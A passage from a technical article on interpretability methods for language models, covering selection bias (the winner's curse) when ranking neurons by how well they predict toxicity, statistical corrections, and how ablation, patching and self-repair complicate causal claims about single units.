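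Real neurons are correlated, which lowers these figures. If two neurons have nearly the same activations, chance raises or lowers their scores by nearly the same amount, so together they count as little more than one draw. If the 348,160 neurons came in groups of ten identical copies, there would be 34,816 independent draws, and the best would score about 0.67 on 100 texts per class. With groups of a hundred, the best would score about 0.65. The drop is modest because the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws.

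The figures can be much lower for SAE features, because the formula assumes that no two texts tie. A feature that is zero on all but five of 200 texts cannot score above 0.525, even if all five are toxic.

### The winner's curse

Units that do predict the behaviour get inflated scores too. Take a neuron with a true AUROC of 0.60, measured on 100 texts per class with a standard error of 0.04. Suppose that a researcher looks only at neurons that score above c = 0.69. This one clears the bar in about 1% of samples, and only when luck adds at least 0.09 to its score. Its average score in those samples is

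A + SE × φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)), where t = (c − A)/SE

Here A is the true AUROC and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With t = 2.25, the average is 0.60 + 0.04 × 2.60 = 0.70, so the neuron's advantage over chance looks twice as large as it is. A neuron with a true AUROC of 0.70 passes the threshold in about 61% of samples, and its average score in those samples is 0.72. A neuron with a true AUROC of 0.80 nearly always passes, so its average score has almost no bias.

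A neuron with an inflated score can still be a real predictor. If 1,000 of the 348,160 neurons had a true AUROC of 0.60 and the rest were independent noise, about 12 of the 1,000 would score above 0.69, along with perhaps one noise neuron. Nearly all the neurons above 0.69 would then be real predictors with exaggerated scores.

Geneticists call this bias the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Zöllner and Pritchard (2007), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, explained that the bias depends on power, a study's chance of detecting a real effect. Selecting significant results adds little bias when power is high, because most samples give a significant result anyway, but when power is low, a real effect reaches significance only if chance inflates its estimate.

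*The projack*, a paper about correcting the bias, describes a study that tested 480,000 genetic variants in about 1,350 people with psoriasis and 1,400 without. The researchers then retested leading variants in a larger sample of about 5,000 people with the disease and 5,000 without. All ten variants listed had weaker associations the second time. One variant's odds ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.09, where 1 means no association. The strongest association, with an odds ratio of 2.78, weakened comparatively little, as expected from the argument about power.

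Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, tested for this effect in 1,652 associations from 100 papers that reported both original findings and attempts to replicate them. If the original effect sizes had been accurate, about 1,498 should have reached p < 0.05 in the new samples, but only 793 did. Correcting for the winner's curse reduced the expected number to 888, which accounts for most of the shortfall. Much of the rest came from misreported sample sizes and from replications in people of different ancestry. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected prediction was 458 replications, and 457 occurred.

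That close match does not hold everywhere. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, report that the winner's curse is often not enough to explain failed replications, and point to confounding as another cause. This matters for language models because a neuron that only tracks text length would keep its score on new comments from the same dataset if length and toxicity are correlated there. Detecting the problem would require texts in which length and toxicity are unrelated.

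Correlation can also make a replication misleading. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) compared two independent sets of participants from UK Biobank, a large British health study. For type 2 diabetes, 31 variants passed the genome-wide threshold in one set, and 29 of them had larger effects in the other set, the opposite of the usual shrinkage. But the 31 variants were so strongly correlated that removing the redundant ones left only two, so the same chance underestimate in the first set had affected nearly all of them. If high-scoring neurons are similarly correlated, 31 of them may amount to only two independent findings.

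### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to rank the units on one set of texts and report their scores on another. The luck that put a unit at the top does not carry over, so the second score is unbiased. Using texts that the model never saw in training is not enough by itself. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language-model leaderboards, points out that even with held-out test questions, the bias remains if the ranking and the reported score come from the same run. The bias also returns if the researcher scores 100 units on the second set and reports the best of them. With 100 texts per class, the best of 100 noise units would score about 0.60.

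Splitting a fixed sample makes the search less accurate. With 200 texts per class, the best of the 348,160 noise neurons scores about 0.63. Holding back half the texts raises that score to 0.69, so more real predictors score below the best noise neuron. Many geneticists pool the two samples for their final estimate, but Palmer and Pe'er point out that this reintroduces some of the bias. Language model researchers can often collect more text easily, so they have less reason to pool samples unless the behaviour is rare or people have to label each example.

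Shrinkage avoids the split by using all the scores to estimate how much of their spread is due to noise. Suppose the AUROCs of a model's neurons have a standard deviation of 0.05, and noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.04. Variances add, so the true scores have a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.04²) = 0.03, and 0.03²/0.05² = 36% of the variance is real. If the true scores and the noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate keeps 36% of each neuron's distance from 0.5. The top neuron of 348,160 would score around 0.73, but its true AUROC would be nearer 0.58. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same correction for choosing the best of several proposed changes to an AI system.

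The result depends on the assumed distribution of true scores. If a few neurons are excellent predictors and the rest are noise, assuming a bell curve is wrong, and the formula shrinks the excellent neurons' scores far too much. More flexible methods estimate the distribution from the data, but they need at least 30 independent signals, according to Forde and colleagues. In their tests, methods that corrected each genetic variant separately often gave worse estimates than no correction. Their own method, which simulates repeated studies, reduced the squared error by about 40% for body mass index and height. When all units have the same standard error, this kind of shrinkage moves every score towards 0.5 without changing the order, so it cannot improve the choice of units.

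A threshold limits how many noise units get onto the list, which is a separate problem from inflated scores. At p < 0.05, about 17,400 of 348,160 noise neurons would pass. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests makes even one false positive unlikely, which is the reasoning behind the genome-wide threshold in genetics. With 100 texts per class, a neuron then needs an AUROC of about 0.71 to pass, and one with a true AUROC of 0.60 would pass only 0.3% of the time. With 1,000 texts per class, the required AUROC drops to 0.57, and the same neuron would pass more than 99% of the time.

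*Resampling to Address the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Analysis* notes that stricter thresholds also make the winner's curse worse for the results that pass. The neuron with a true AUROC of 0.60 has an average measured AUROC of 0.72 when it passes a threshold of 0.71. Dividing the significance level by the full number of neurons is probably too strict, since many neurons are correlated and the genome-wide threshold is based only on the number of independent tests.

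Limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives on the list, is less demanding than limiting the chance of having any. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) does this with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Correlated tests can call for a more cautious version, which *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) applies to pairs of neurons. This version works under any pattern of correlation, but divides the cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for m tests. For 348,160 neurons, this makes the cutoff about 13 times stricter.

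Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate with "knockoffs", a method designed to account for correlations between features. It creates an artificial copy of each SAE feature that has the same correlations with the other features but is generated without using the labels. A classifier then receives the originals and copies together. A feature that adds no information should score below its copy as often as above it, so the number of features scoring well below their copies estimates how many score well above them by chance. Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 film-review sentences and kept 129 features at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

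The method needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. A rare feature that responds to one kind of insult could easily not be among those 512. Enkhbayar also made the copies on the assumption that activations follow a bell curve, which poorly describes features that are usually zero, so the 10% is approximate.

A permutation test needs no such assumption. The researcher shuffles the labels, rescores every unit, records the best score, and repeats this many times. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so it preserves the correlations between units. The p-value of the best real score is (1 + k)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and k is the number whose best score is at least as high. With 20 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05. The researcher can reuse the stored activations, so the test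 requires only computing time. However, it doesn't measure how much a real predictor's score is inflated.

### An accurate score still does not identify a cause

All these remedies address how well a unit predicts the behaviour, not whether it causes it. Unit C in the last section caused nothing, yet it would keep its AUROC of 0.83 on a million texts and pass every threshold above. A unit that does cause the behaviour but scores at chance would never be selected.

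*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes errors of estimation from measuring a different quantity from the one in the claim. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for the number of tests, found regions that seemed to respond. Correction fixes that problem but not the one in the paper's own example, in which probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. A random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and a probe can use it. The probes read whole layers, so these results do not show how single units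 would score.

Enkhbayar's study has the same limit. It describes the 129 features as real computational patterns, but the test only compared activations with people's ratings of the reviews. A feature that passes helps predict those ratings beyond what the other 511 features offer. This is better evidence than a marginal score, since a feature that only duplicates the others should fail, but Enkhbayar did not ablate any of the features.

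### Ablation effects shrink too

Selection inflates causal measurements in the same way. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of writing something toxic after any prompt. A researcher ablates 1,000 neurons one at a time, none of which affects toxicity, and samples one continuation for each of 500 prompts per ablation. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the ablation with the lowest rate will appear to reduce toxicity from 30% to about 23%. On new samples, its rate would return to about 30%.

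Selection can even reverse the sign of an effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives an example in which a change does harm equal to one standard error of the measurement. For instance, an ablation might raise toxicity by 2 points when the standard error is also 2 points. A researcher who keeps only the ablations that seem to help will keep this one 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to lower toxicity by about 1 point on average.

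Neuroscientists call choosing and testing on the same data "double dipping". *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warns that it can distort the results and invalidate the statistics. Always picking the model's most likely next token would remove the randomness of sampling, but the ablation might still suit those 500 prompts by chance.

The bias is subtler when the researcher chooses neurons by AUROC and then ablates them on the same prompts. In the weighted-sum model, replacing a neuron's activation with its average narrows the difference in behaviour between toxic and harmless prompts by the neuron's weight b times the difference in its activation. If activations follow bell curves, a true AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to an activation difference of 0.36 standard deviations, and a lucky score of 0.70 corresponds to 0.74. The ablation would then have an effect of 0.74b on the prompts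 used for selection and 0.36b on new ones. If b is zero, both effects are zero, so here the bias can only exaggerate an effect that exists. Testing on prompts not used for selection avoids both kinds of bias, and Cavus and colleagues used 500 held-out samples for their interventions.

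## How is a unit's causal effect measured, and when does the measurement mislead?

Testing an ablation on new prompts removes the bias from selecting units that scored well by chance, but a unit's apparent effect can still double depending on which value replaces its activation.

### What each intervention compares

In a made-up example, a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on a hostile prompt, 0.5 on a polite version of the same prompt, and 0.8 on average over ordinary text. Each 1.0 of activation adds 0.4 to M, the measure of the behaviour, and no other unit reacts when this neuron's activation changes.

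| Intervention | New activation | Fall in M | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | +1 |
| Scaling by one half | 1.0 | 0.40 | −0.33 |
| Mean ablation | 0.8 | 0.48 | −0.60 |
| Patching from the polite prompt | 0.5 | 0.60 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0.80 | −1.67 |
| Steering up to 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.60 | +6.33 |

Zero ablation compares the normal run with one in which the neuron's activation is set to zero. Most SAE features are normally zero, but a neuron may never be near zero on real text. Mean ablation instead sets the neuron to its average activation, so that it carries no information about the particular text. Resample ablation, a variant, uses the neuron's activation on a randomly chosen text and averages the results over many texts. Its average effect here would also be 0.48, but every value it inserts is one that the neuron really takes.

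Patching compares two particular prompts, so if they differ only in hostility, the effect reflects what the neuron contributes because of the hostility. In the reverse patch, which tests sufficiency, researchers often divide the change in M by the difference in M between the two prompts. A score of 0 then means no effect, and 1 means the behaviour fully returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that the score can fall outside this range if a patch overshoots or pushes the model the opposite way.

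Scaling multiplies the unit's activation by a constant, which can weaken the unit without removing it. Steering adds a multiple of the unit's output vector to the residual stream, even on text where the unit is inactive. The measured effect depends on the strength chosen and may be far larger than the unit's effect in normal use.

The last column of the table puts all these interventions on one scale, which Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, define as

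λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the new activation, m is the midpoint between the activations on the two prompts, and Δ is the activation on the second prompt minus that on the first. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's activation. Zero ablation corresponds to a dose well below −1 in this example. Its dose varies between pairs of prompts, so an average over many texts mixes interventions of different strengths.

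Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models judge whether factual statements are true, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping the activation of a single neuron reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers from 7.78 to 3.67. In each of the other models, swapping the activations of two neurons also removed more than half of the margin. The team first noticed these neurons because they separated true from false statements most sharply, so in this case high discrimination did help locate neurons with a causal effect. However, the result covers only a handful of neurons and is weak evidence about the rest of the ranking.

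### Attribution from gradients

Running the model separately for every neuron is expensive. One of the models that Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined has 350,208 feed-forward neurons, so testing each of them on 1,000 prompts would take 350 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

sᵢ(x) ≈ (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

The first factor is the difference in the unit's activation between the original input x and the contrasting input x′. The second is the gradient, the rate at which M changes for a small change in the activation. Running the model once on each input gives all the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives all the gradients. To approximate an ablation, a researcher replaces aᵢ(x′) with zero or the unit's average activation.

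For the neuron above, the formula gives 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is exact because M is linear in the activation. The formula can be badly wrong when M is nonlinear. Suppose M is a probability with log-odds of 6, and one neuron adds 8 to the log-odds. Ablating that neuron lowers the log-odds to −2 and the probability from 0.998 to 0.12. But the formula predicts a fall of only 0.02, because the probability curve is almost flat where the log-odds are 6.

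Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Li and Subramani used five points, which would give an estimated fall of 0.94 if the log-odds rose evenly along the path, close to the true 0.88. In real models, however, they found that this method and relevance patching, which modifies the backward pass, identified largely different sets of neurons for the same task. The average overlap was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical sets. Gradient scores are therefore better for shortlisting units than for confirming that they cause a behaviour.

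### How far zero and mean ablation agree

Zero ablation can show that a neuron has an effect when mean ablation shows none. If a neuron's activation is 3.0 on every text, replacing it with its mean changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes whatever the neuron contributes. Because the activation never varies, the neuron's AUROC is exactly 0.5. It might still make the model more toxic on all prompts without explaining the differences in toxicity between prompts.

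Zero ablation and mean ablation often give similar results for large sets of units. Li and Subramani tested five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They selected the neurons with high attribution scores on at least half of a task's prompts, ablated them together, and measured accuracy on that task and the others. The accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.86 for sets chosen with integrated gradients and 0.80 for sets chosen with relevance patching. For sets of whole attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) and feed-forward blocks, the correlation was 0.97 with either attribution method.

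The average effects were also close. Both zero and mean ablation of the sets chosen with integrated gradients removed 49% of the original accuracy, after subtracting the loss from ablating random neurons. The gaps were largest for relevance patching in the two Llama models, where the effect was 48% under zero ablation and 39% under mean ablation in one model, and 49% and 36% in the other. The sets typically contained hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the agreement may not hold for neurons ablated one at a time.

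*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found much less agreement. A reward model scores possible replies, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Tanwar and Atanasova trained each of six models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, and ran each of these 18 combinations three times. They then ablated the neurons with the highest average activations and measured how often the models still preferred the reply that people had preferred. Guessing would match people's choice half the time.

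Average accuracy for the 18 combinations ranged from 48% to 68% after zero ablation, but from 7% to 79% after mean ablation. The reported variance was 0.06 to 4.6 for zero ablation and 3.3 to 42.7 for mean ablation, and Tanwar and Atanasova chose zero ablation because it was more stable. That was reasonable in practice, but stability does not make zero ablation the better measure of what the neurons do. Nine of the 18 zero-ablated averages were within three points of 50%, and models reduced to guessing will get similar scores in every run. A model that scores 7% must still distinguish the replies to choose the worse one so consistently, so mean ablation must have changed how that model used the distinction, not simply erased it.

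### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can create a combination of activations that no text would produce, and the model's response then may not reflect how it normally works. For example, before predicting a token, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the division amplifies everything that remains.

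Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the effect on a token's logit, its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If S′ is the divisor after the ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the component's own contribution

Suppose the logit is 10 and the component contributes 0.3 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, removing the component lowers the logit by only 0.11. If the ratio is 1.04, removing it raises the logit by 0.09, so a helpful component appears harmful.

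Rushing and Nanda examined one attention head on the tokens where it contributed most. They found a ratio above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and several models, they roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues altered only one or two neurons, and attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling. Researchers can prevent the rescaling by holding S at its original value during the ablation.

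Steering and amplified patching carry a greater risk of misleading results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15, and shows that many kinds of intervention move activations away from their natural distribution. Suppose a unit's activation never exceeds 4 on real text, but values above 10 switch on a later unit that produces insults. Steering the first unit to 20 would make the model insulting, although that unit never contributes to insults in normal use.

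A patch can keep each unit within its normal range and still produce a combination of values that rarely occurs. For example, two units with a correlation of 0.95 are usually high together or low together, so a patch that leaves one at 1.5 standard deviations above its average and moves the other to 1.5 below creates an extremely rare combination. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of values is given their correlations, would be 9.5 for this pair, against 1.5 if both were high. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patches with a distance above 2 and treats them as suspect if they also have a substantial effect. A flag doesn't prove that the measurement is misleading, because an unusual activation can still act through the model's normal pathways.

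### General damage

An ablation can reduce a model's insults just by making it write nonsense. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random components, which helps to expose such damage, but random units may matter less to the model in general than the chosen ones. Li and Subramani therefore also compared the units chosen for each task with those chosen for the other five.

Ablating the whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks that integrated gradients chose for a task lowered accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those chosen for another task. The components were important for the task, but about as important for the other tasks. With individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, so much of the effect was specific to the task. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the neurons chosen for addition removed all of the model's accuracy on addition, and the equivalent loss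 on three multiple-choice tasks was 55% to 72%. Ablating neurons chosen for other tasks still removed 26% to 31% of accuracy on the same four tasks, so the general damage was considerable. Random and other-task sets may also differ from the tested units in how active they normally are, so activity-matched controls are needed.

Patching needs controls for the same reason. Tanwar and Atanasova copied activations from their helpfulness and harmlessness models into the model trained for both, and scored whether the two sources moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks, the average score was +0.375 for random neurons but −0.5 for neurons that ranked high in both single-purpose models. Since the two patches tend to have similar effects even on randomly chosen neurons, the opposite effects of the shared neurons are more convincing. But on helpfulness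 tasks, both averages were close to zero.

### Redundancy, self-repair and interactions

Suppose a model writes an insult whenever unit A or unit B is active, and both are active on the same 35 of 100 prompts. The model also writes insults on another 5 prompts for unrelated reasons.

| Units ablated | Insulting continuations per 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A | 40 |
| B | 40 |
| A and B | 5 |

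As in the earlier refusal example, neither single ablation shows any effect, yet the pair produces 35 of the 40 insults. A researcher who had picked A and B for their high discrimination scores might wrongly dismiss both as correlates. The interaction between them is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I_AB = s_AB − s_A − s_B = 35 − 0 − 0 = 35

Interactions can also be negative. In the earlier example, ablating the layer-5 unit alone lowered y by 0.35, and ablating the layer-6 unit alone lowered it by 0.5. Ablating both lowers y by 0.5, rather than the 0.85 expected from adding the two effects, because the layer-5 unit affects y only through the layer-6 unit. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showing that interactions also affect patching estimates and grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

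Real models have backups of this kind. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which some researchers had suspected was the cause. Rushing and Nanda later found self-repair after ablating single attention heads on general text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and it sometimes overcorrected.

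Some of this compensation comes from later units that oppose an earlier one. If unit P adds 1 to a logit and also causes unit N to subtract 0.7, removing P lowers the logit by only 0.3. The ablation correctly predicts the effect of removing P but understates P's direct effect on the logit. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the self-repair to small groups of such opposing neurons, and the groups differed from prompt to prompt. They doubted that self-repair as a whole had a single explanation.

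Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that the compensating units are "counterweights" that oppose the signal all the time. In their account, a later unit's contribution to the answer is a straight line in the dose applied to the earlier neuron:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A counterweight has a negative γ, so its contribution rises as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. This is good evidence for a gradual response in the true-or-false task, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the units were chosen for their links to words about truth and falsity.

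The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary". Three attention heads help copy the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

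### What a null ablation leaves open

Suppose that B is dormant: it stays at zero while A works and takes over only when A is ablated. B then has an AUROC of 0.5, and ablating it alone changes nothing, as with a unit unrelated to insults. An engineer who dismissed B and then ablated A would still get 40 insulting continuations. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. A low discrimination score and an ablation with no effect therefore do not rule out that a unit can cause the behaviour.

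The counterweight account leads to the same conclusion. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes 0 in the normal model (λ = 1) and 1 when the earlier neuron's signal is reversed (λ = −1).

To find such backups, Gong and colleagues first remove the main components, then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablations. When they instead removed three other heads with a similar overall effect, the figure fell to 40%, so the method depends on already knowing the main components. They tested the method on attention heads, and applying it to neurons would require many more runs.

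Whether an ablation shows an effect also depends on the measure. If an ablation reduces the margin between "Mary" and "John" from 2.57 to 0.1, the model still answers "Mary", so its accuracy does not change. Averaging over prompts can hide effects too. Li and Subramani ablated 256 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that recurred across prompts in this name task, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Ablating the top-scoring features for each prompt instead reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000.

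A causal claim must specify its intervention, baseline and metric. "This neuron does not affect toxicity" specifies none of them. Others could check the claim that replacing the neuron's activation with its average over harmless comments, while leaving every other unit free to respond, did not change the share of toxic continuations on 500 new prompts. That claim could be true even if setting the activation to zero, or also removing the neuron's backup, would make the model less toxic.

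## Do highly selective units matter more when they are removed?

Researchers tested this on image classifiers several years before anyone ranked neurons for toxicity. Their answers seemed to conflict, mainly because they differed in whether they measured the damage on the class a unit responds to or on all classes together, and in whether they removed units one at a time or in groups. These experiments, from 2018 to 2021, used much smaller networks than today's, but the same two differences in method explain much of the disagreement among studies from 2025 and 2026.

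### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared how selective a unit was with how much harm its removal did. They defined class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that averages 3.0 on pictures of dogs and 1.0 on everything else scores 0.5, and so does a unit that averages 0.03 and 0.01. Like AUROC, the index is a marginal score, but it ignores how far the activations on the two groups of pictures overlap.

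The team studied a small network that reads handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). In the two larger networks, a "unit" was a feature map, the output of one filter at every position in the image. The team set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images grew.

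In the digit network, selectivity and damage had a Spearman correlation of 0.095, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical rankings. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the index with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

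The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Pooling the layers may have strengthened the correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while the damage from ablation fell. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network. They had tested only selectivity for classes, and noted that the result might not hold for units that respond to simpler features.

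### Damage to a single class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also recorded accuracy on each class. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Since all 365 classes had the same number of test images, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

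This averaging can produce a negative correlation even if every selective unit is vital to its own class. In a network with ten classes, removing a selective unit might lower accuracy by 20 points on one class and leave the others unchanged, an average drop of 2 points. If removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy by 3 points on every class, the average drop is 3 points. The unselective unit then matters more for overall accuracy, even though removing the selective one does nearly seven times as much damage to a single class.

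Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective unit from their place-recognition network reduced overall accuracy less than removing a less selective one, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

The largest of 365 accuracy losses is partly due to chance, just as the highest of many AUROCs is. Suppose an ablation changes whether the network is right on a random 5% of images, with gains and losses equally likely. With 200 test images per class, the worst-hit class would lose about 5 points by chance, so losses above 10 points are probably real. For the team's ImageNet tests, which had 1,000 classes and only 50 images per class, the same calculation gives a chance loss of about 10 points for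 the worst-hit class.

Removing a unit also does not always do the most harm to the class that the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be harmed most from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On units from two networks that it had not seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Selectivity therefore provides a lot of information about which class will be harmed most, but the prediction was still wrong for most units.

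For an unwanted behaviour, the relevant measure is how much ablation damages the class, because an engineer who ablates a toxicity neuron wants toxicity to fall, and any loss of overall accuracy is a side effect. But image classifiers are an easier case than language models, which can detect an insult without writing one. In an image classifier, the class that a unit detects is also the answer the network has to give, so a bed detector supports the answer "bedroom" almost by definition.

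### Training networks to be less selective

An ablation shows what happens to a finished network that developed with the unit in place. It cannot show whether the network needed selective units to begin with, and redundancy can hide the effect of removing one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training. They trained image classifiers to minimise

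loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. For each value of α, 20 networks were trained from different random starting points.

On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, networks trained in the usual way (α = 0) had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity (α > 0) reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, a different network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 20.

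A network could satisfy the penalty by moving the same class information into combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, though it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

These results show that image classifiers can work well with few selective units, but an ordinary network may still depend on the selective units it has learned. This matters to an engineer who wants to make an existing model less toxic, because they have to work with the units that model has. The experiment also changed all the units at once and measured accuracy over all classes, so it does not contradict Zhou and colleagues' findings on single classes.

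The two researchers proposed a better test in a second paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). If selective neurons are necessary, they wrote, ablating a neuron that responds to curves should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and ablating a more selective neuron should reduce it further. They recommended comparing this with the effect of removing a "curve" direction spread over many units. If removing the direction does more damage, the network relies more on the combination of units than on single neurons.

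### Three rankings in a multilingual language model

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared a marginal score with two joint ones. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, a model that predicts words in many languages, and with grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. Nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers gave 156 usable combinations. Their "neurons" were the 768 residual-stream values that represent a word at a given layer, not feed-forward neurons.

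They ranked the 768 neurons in three ways:

- The linear ranking trains a linear probe on all the neurons and orders them by the size of their weights.
- The Gaussian ranking fits bell curves to the activations and keeps adding whichever neuron most improves the resulting probe.
- The "probeless" ranking uses the difference in class means, for example between past-tense and present-tense words. If an attribute has more than two values, it adds up the absolute differences between all pairs.

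The team then distinguished the information that neurons encode from the information that the model uses. To measure what the neurons encode, they trained classifiers on only the top-ranked neurons. The Gaussian ranking performed best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking for large ones. The difference in means usually performed worse than both.

To measure what the model uses, researchers changed the top-ranked neurons and checked which word the model then predicted. A change succeeded if it altered only the chosen attribute. If that attribute was tense, for example, "makes" had to become "made", not "make" or "prepared". Setting neurons to zero revealed little. In layer 2, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 neurons without affecting the predictions, and no ranking did clearly better than the others.

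Shifting the neurons towards their averages for the other value of the attribute had much larger effects than zeroing them. The top-ranked neuron moved by eight times the difference between the two averages, and lower-ranked neurons moved by smaller multiples. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons from the probeless ranking changed the gender and nothing else in 37% of predictions, while zeroing the same 50 never did.

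Antverg and Belinkov give detailed results for English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender at each of the three layers. The averages over these nine cases are:

| Ranking | Predictions with only the attribute changed | Neurons shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 36% | 44 |
| Linear probe | 32% | 79 |
| Gaussian probe | 25% | 96 |

The difference in means had the highest success rate in five of the nine cases, and the linear probe had the highest in the other four. The difference in means also needed the fewest neurons in eight cases and tied for the fewest in the ninth.

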